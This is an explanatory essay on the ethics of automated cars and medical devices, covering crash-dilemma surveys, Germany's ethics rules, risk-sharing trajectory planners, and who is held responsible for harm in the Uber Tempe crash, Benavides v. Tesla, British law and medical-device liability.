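Public debate about ethics in automated cars has mostly concerned a different kind of rule, about whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes an online game that presented such dilemmas and collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In one example from MIT News, a car can spare either law-abiding bystanders or pedestrians who may be jaywalking, and most players spared the bystanders. Players also tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The countries formed three broad clusters, and the preference for the young, for example, was weaker in one that included many Asian countries.

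The players chose to take part and were younger and more often male than the general population, so the results are not a reliable poll. Critics object more fundamentally that the dilemmas misrepresent the problem. Nyholm and Smids had argued in 2016 that automated-car crashes differ from the philosophers' trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The outcomes in that problem are certain, while a car can only estimate what will happen. The problem also concerns one person's choice at one moment, whereas engineers, companies and regulators decide in advance how whole fleets will behave. Both points seem to apply to the game, which shows each player who will die and asks that player alone to choose. Himmelreich added in 2018 that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view, also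 raise ethical questions and are far more common.

The crashes described earlier support the critics. In Tempe, Uber's car needed to recognize a woman crossing the road and brake, not choose between victims. In Santa Monica, a slightly lower speed past the school could have prevented the collision. A car that applies ethical rules only in a dilemma has probably already missed its best chance to avoid harm.

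*The Moral Machine experiment* presents its survey as evidence of what people find acceptable, and the survey is still useful for that. If a government adopts rules most people dislike, they may refuse to buy or tolerate the cars. But a popular preference can be unjust. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and it would be deeply wrong to program a car to protect her less for that reason.

### Germany's rules of 2017

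In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a 14-member panel that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission (2017) published 20 rules, which allow automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. The rules also require designers to prevent dilemmas where possible, through measures such as better brakes, defensive driving, and a restricted operating area.

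In unavoidable crashes, the commission puts human life above animals and property. It prohibits any choice between people based on features such as age or sex, so a car in Germany could not follow the Moral Machine players' preference for the young. It considers true life-or-death dilemmas too dependent on the circumstances to program in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court might not find the driver culpable. The commission doubts that programmers can turn such after-the-fact judgments into general instructions.

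One of the rules forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if it matters whether the people at risk have been identified. As with vaccination, a policy of causing fewer injuries can be fair to everyone before anyone knows who will be in danger. Once a car has identified a particular person on the sidewalk, steering into her to save two others uses her as a means of protecting them. The rule also says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, which would prohibit a car from saving its passengers at a pedestrian's expense.

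Germany wrote part of this into law in 2021. Driverless vehicles there must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The commission acknowledged that cars did not yet have the information they have in textbook dilemmas, so its guidance on preventing dangerous situations mattered more in practice at the time than its guidance on choosing between victims.

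### Sharing risk on the road

Cars distribute small risks all the time without facing any dilemma. Moving away from a cyclist, for example, may bring a car closer to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed a planner that makes such trade-offs explicit (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023).

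In each cycle, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user. Risk is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact, but not on anyone's age or sex. The planner first rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk, as long as others are available. It then compares the remaining paths by their cost, which includes comfort and progress as well as risk. The risk part of the cost is

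J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk per road user, so a low value means low total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which measures inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence. It represents the worst-off.
- J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for creating them.
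- w_B, w_E and w_M are the weights, which someone has to choose.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or swing wide toward an oncoming car. These invented figures give each person's risk in millionths:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk (J_B) | Average difference (J_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Swing wide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

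Passing closely has the lower total risk, but the cyclist bears nearly all of it. If only these two terms count and have equal weights, the cost is 8.3 for passing closely and 4.3 for swinging wide, so the car swings wide. If w_B is more than seven times w_E, the car passes closely. The term for the worst-off doesn't always protect the cyclist. It could also favor passing closely, because a head-on crash might be the worst outcome on either path.

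The researchers compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimized only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one left the car's own risk similar but greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, though they still faced more risk than the car's occupants.

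The simulated crashes provide weaker support. The total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. But so far they have shown a fairer distribution only of estimated risk, not of injuries. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the evaluation.

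The equality term can also have a perverse effect. Suppose that on one path the passenger's risk is 1 and a pedestrian's is 3. The average is 2 and the difference is 2, for a cost of 4. On another path both have a risk of 3, so the average is 3, the difference is zero and the cost is 3. With equal weights and nothing else to separate the paths, the planner would choose the second, tripling the passenger's risk without helping the pedestrian. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. A larger w_B would prevent it here but would allow more inequality elsewhere.

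The responsibility term is the most debatable. It would give less weight to the risk to a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules, even a child who runs into the road. One purpose is to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100%, and they assign some responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass. But they recognize that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

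### What is left to people

People still have to choose the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues revised theirs after interviewing four academics who had all published on such rules. One suggestion led them to make the robot consult the patient when she wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. This was an improvement, but they interviewed no patients or nurses, who would probably have raised other issues. A night nurse, for example, might have spotted the problem with the sleeping patient.

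Setting the weights is harder, because they determine how much danger one person bears for another's benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues think the values should come from a social consensus, but they also suggest letting individual users choose. Individual choice suits an insulin pump, because the wearer bears most of the risk from her own suspension threshold, but it doesn't suit a car, because passengers have an incentive to choose settings that protect them at a pedestrian's expense. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines for the car industry, leaves such conflicts between rights to lawmakers, who can at least hear from both sides.

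Lawmakers also have to decide when a person may overrule the machine. Lütge and colleagues would let drivers override the system at any time up to level 3. At level 4 they would allow an override only when it doesn't undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay, and at level 5 they see no need for one. They reason that a sudden intervention can disrupt a sound plan and endanger everyone nearby. But a driver at level 4 may see a danger that the sensors have missed, and a delay could be fatal.

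Finally, someone has to revise the rules when they go wrong. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because the software misapplied a reasonable rule against holding up priority vehicles. The enforcer for the care robot can load new rules while the robot is running, so a hospital could correct a mistake, or introduce a new one, the same day. The German commission recommended an independent public agency to study what goes wrong with automated vehicles and pass on the lessons. Such an agency could also test each new exception against the old ones before it reaches thousands of machines.

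## Who answers for the harm when a person was supposed to be watching?

When an automated machine injures someone, the person assigned to watch it is usually the easiest to blame. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In 2025 a Florida jury put most of the fault for another death on a driver who had looked away from the road, but it also found Tesla, the maker of his driver-assistance system, liable for $243 million. British law will protect the person in the driving seat of an authorized self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives. In medicine, the clinician is often the first held responsible, and doctors want that to change.

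### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control to prevent it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel lacks that control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabeled vial lacks that knowledge. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions.

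A programmer who writes every rule can in principle predict what the machine will do. If the machine learns from data, she sets up the learning process, but neither she nor the operator can foresee all the resulting behavior. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

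His argument seems to require too much foresight. The owner of a tiger knows that it may bite someone, even if she can't predict whom. Similarly, engineers whose software misses one pedestrian in 10,000 can measure that rate and decide whether it is low enough to release the car, without knowing which pedestrian it will miss. We can blame them if they released the car even though the rate was too high, or if they never measured it. A gap in responsibility remains when developers have taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still kills someone in a way that nobody foresaw. That can happen with a bridge too, but it is probably more common with learning machines.

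Several people can also share the blame. If one team chose poor training data, another skipped a test and a manager ignored a complaint, each did something wrong, even if no single mistake would have caused the death on its own. The drawback is that each person can blame the others.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could do this for an autonomous weapon, and an executive could for a fleet of automated taxis. Accepting responsibility wouldn't make the executive guilty of anything, so punishing him for an unforeseeable death would still seem unfair. But it would give him a strong reason to refuse an unsafe release, and the victim's family would know who owed them an explanation.

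Compensating an injured person is easier than deciding who is to blame, because the law can require a company to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody there was careless. This leaves open who is morally responsible, but the injured person can be compensated without an answer.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

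One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Thinking the valve had closed, the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but the panel's designers had made it much more likely.

Assigning a supervisor can hide a design fault even when investigators are honest. Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous errors and its supervisor catches 80 of them. The other 20 lead to crashes, and in each one the supervisor failed to intervene. If the software made ten times as many errors and the supervisor caught the same share, there would be 200 crashes, and the supervisor would have failed to intervene in all of them. When a person's job is to catch every error, every crash the software causes also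 involves human error, so counting human errors can't show whether the design is safe.

Companies often promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. The University of Miami School of Law's talk summary, *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, contrasts this promise with the reality that control is spread among many people. But a supervisor who takes the blame isn't always a moral crumple zone, because sometimes she could easily have prevented the harm.

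### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing of what Uber's software and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, did before the car killed Elaine Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
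| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
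| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

Even after the delay, the car didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to do so only if that could prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency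 and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to Newsday (2023).

The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a curve 74 meters from the point of impact, traveling at 20 meters per second. An operator who took 2.25 seconds to brake, the average for urgent takeovers in the 129 studies described earlier, would have traveled 45 meters before braking and about 22 more before stopping, with about seven to spare. But the software gave no useful warning, and drivers without an alert took 0.58 seconds longer on average.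 With that delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg if she was in its path, but at about 20 mph instead of 39. She would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, but the margin was smaller than the length of Vasquez's distraction suggests.

Uber's managers had months to prevent the crash. About five months before it, they had removed the second employee from each car, partly to run more cars. That left one operator to watch the road and record problems on a tablet. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

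The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

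### Who faced prosecution

A neighboring county's prosecutor decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had previously worked with the company. The prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but her one-page letter doesn't explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported.

Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job". Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually without a second employee in the car.

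*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in that situation. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds.

Tempe isn't a good example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because people at Uber could have foreseen the failure without predicting what a neural network would learn. Uber's engineers had chosen the delay, the braking limits and the rule about reclassified objects, and they had made no allowance for the jaywalkers that the company trained its operators to expect.

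Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had real control and broke a rule meant to prevent this danger. Elish's idea better describes how punishment was distributed, since only Vasquez, the person closest to the crash, was convicted of a crime, although her managers had helped create the conditions for it. Prosecutors may have had good reasons not to charge Uber, since it is hard to prove that a company committed a crime, but they haven't published their reasons.

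### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the SUV with her.

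Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, a jury had cleared the company after hearing that the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the Benavides case was different because the victim was a bystander. Unlike a driver, she had never agreed to use or supervise Autopilot.

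According to WSHB, a law firm that usually represents defendants, jurors had to consider whether the design was defective because drivers could turn Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and because it didn't monitor their attention well enough. They also had to consider whether Tesla's marketing had exaggerated what the system could do. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

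In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025) gives the compensation as $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant, so he won't pay his share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brings its total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

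The percentages reflect, better than a single conviction does, that both the driver and the company could have acted to prevent the crash. McGee could have pulled over before looking for his phone. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, or monitored drivers more closely. But the jury didn't have to explain how it arrived at Tesla's 33%, so other carmakers can't tell from the verdict how much monitoring would be enough.

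The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). This argument is weaker when the product contributes to the driver's recklessness. Driver-assistance systems make inattention more likely, and a carmaker knows this when it designs one. The plaintiffs say that Tesla also misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

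*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on November 9, 2026 that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict. Tesla's appeal is still pending. Business groups say the verdict could discourage new products, according to *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that liability encourages safer products. Either could be right, depending on whether a company can reduce its liability by improving the design. If juries blame carmakers regardless of how well they monitor drivers, the threat of a lawsuit gives carmakers little reason to improve that monitoring.

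The amount is also in dispute. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla applies the limit to its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the $200 million in punitive damages unchanged.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

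Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns more of this responsibility before a crash happens. Each authorized vehicle must have a company, the "authorized self-driving entity", that answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally commits no offense if it speeds or runs a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time to respond to a takeover request ends.

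If the company's cars drive badly, the government can fine it, require changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorization. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These rules also cover decisions that companies make long before a crash, such as whether to disclose a problem found in testing.

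Compensation follows an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't need to show what went wrong in the software. The insurer has more money and expertise to dispute fault with a manufacturer than an injured pedestrian does.

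The immunity wouldn't have helped Vasquez or McGee, because it applies only to cars that are safe without anyone watching. Uber's test car needed constant supervision, and so does a car on Autopilot. The immunity therefore doesn't protect the people most likely to become moral crumple zones. The Act does address one of the complaints against Tesla by restricting marketing that could make drivers think a car can safely drive itself when it can't.

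### Clinicians, hospitals and device makers

In the United States, a doctor is liable for negligence if she gives worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have. A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees and for its own failures, such as not training staff to use a robot. The device's maker is liable if a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning causes the injury.

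Two rules make it harder for patients to hold makers liable. In most US states, a maker can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the manual says that a display may be wrong, responsibility can shift to a surgeon who has no other way to locate her instrument. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks most state claims over the design of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Some automated insulin systems went through that review and others went through a less strict one, so two wearers with similar injuries can have different rights to sue.

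The lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus-surgery navigation system, involve both the surgeon's role and the maker's. According to Reuters, the two patients who had strokes allege in their suits that the system misled their surgeon about where his instruments were inside their heads. One suit also includes the claim that Acclarent, the maker at the time, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of its new technology before adding it to the product. The current owner disputes any link to the injuries.

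If the display was wrong and the surgeon couldn't have known, the maker was in the best position to prevent the strokes. If the display was right, or the surgeon should have recognized the danger from the anatomy, the surgeon was in the best position to prevent them. The patients were under anesthesia, so they depend on the hospital's and the maker's records to establish which happened.

The European Union has made this kind of claim easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the patient shows that a defect was likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

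### Should developers answer instead of doctors?

The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

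Providers would benefit from a rule that made developers liable, but their argument for it is often right. Suppose a program makes 10 million recommendations a year and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The developer could prevent half of these errors by spending $5 million on testing, or $10,000 per error. Doctors could catch half by spending an extra minute on every recommendation. At $3 a minute, that would cost $30 million, or $60,000 per error. Making the developer liable would encourage testing, the cheaper remedy.

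Doctors should bear more responsibility for errors that depend on a particular patient. A doctor can see that a patient is sweating heavily even if the program has no record of it, and checking may take only seconds. If doctors never had to answer for accepting a bad recommendation, they would have less reason to check. But they should answer only for errors that a competent doctor would have caught in the time available.

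"The developer" may also be more than one company. Many of these devices use a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, which may reveal little about how it trained the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this can make it hard to attribute an error to the device itself. The supplier may also update the model after the device is on sale. A patient could wait years for compensation while the two companies blame each other. It would be fairer for the device maker to pay her and then recover the money from the supplier if the model was at fault, much as a British insurer can from a carmaker.

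### Does responsibility reach the people who could prevent the harm?

| Case or rule | Who answers | Who could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Vasquez in criminal court; Uber through a settlement | Vasquez in the last seconds; Uber's engineers and managers for months before |
| Benavides v. Tesla | McGee for 67% of the fault and Tesla for 33%; only Tesla pays under the verdict | McGee by watching the road; Tesla by restricting Autopilot and monitoring drivers |
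| Authorized self-driving car in Britain | The company for the driving; the insurer pays first | Mainly the company |
| Medical device in the United States | The clinician, hospital or maker, depending on what the patient can prove | The maker for flaws that users can't see; the clinician for errors she can recognize; the hospital for training and staffing |

Comparing Tempe with Key Largo is partly unfair, because the Tempe prosecution was a criminal case and the Key Largo trial was a civil one. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can divide fault among several parties and needs only to find each claim more likely true than not. Uber's settlement may have given Herzberg's family as much as a verdict would have, but without a trial the public never heard the company defend its choices.

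Britain's rule is the clearest because it assigns responsibility before a crash happens, to a company that controls the software, the testing and the operating area. It works only where regulators can establish that a car is safe without a supervisor. Surgery has no equivalent yet, since surgeons still choose the operation, watch the robot and handle complications. Holding the manufacturer responsible for all harm would ignore the harm that surgeons can prevent.

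The position of remote staff is closer to that of drivers under Britain's model than to Vasquez's. The agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, but Waymo chose the question, the video the agent saw and the number of people who had to agree. An employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes at work, and here it also has the most ways to prevent the next one.

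Insulin pumps show most clearly why blaming the overseer can be a poor rule. A wearer who sleeps through an alarm is both the overseer and the victim. In many US states, a jury that found her partly at fault would reduce her compensation, and in a few she could lose all of it. She can't make herself hear an alarm while she is asleep, but the manufacturer can make it louder, have it alert someone else in the house, or design the pump so that fewer failures require her to wake and respond.
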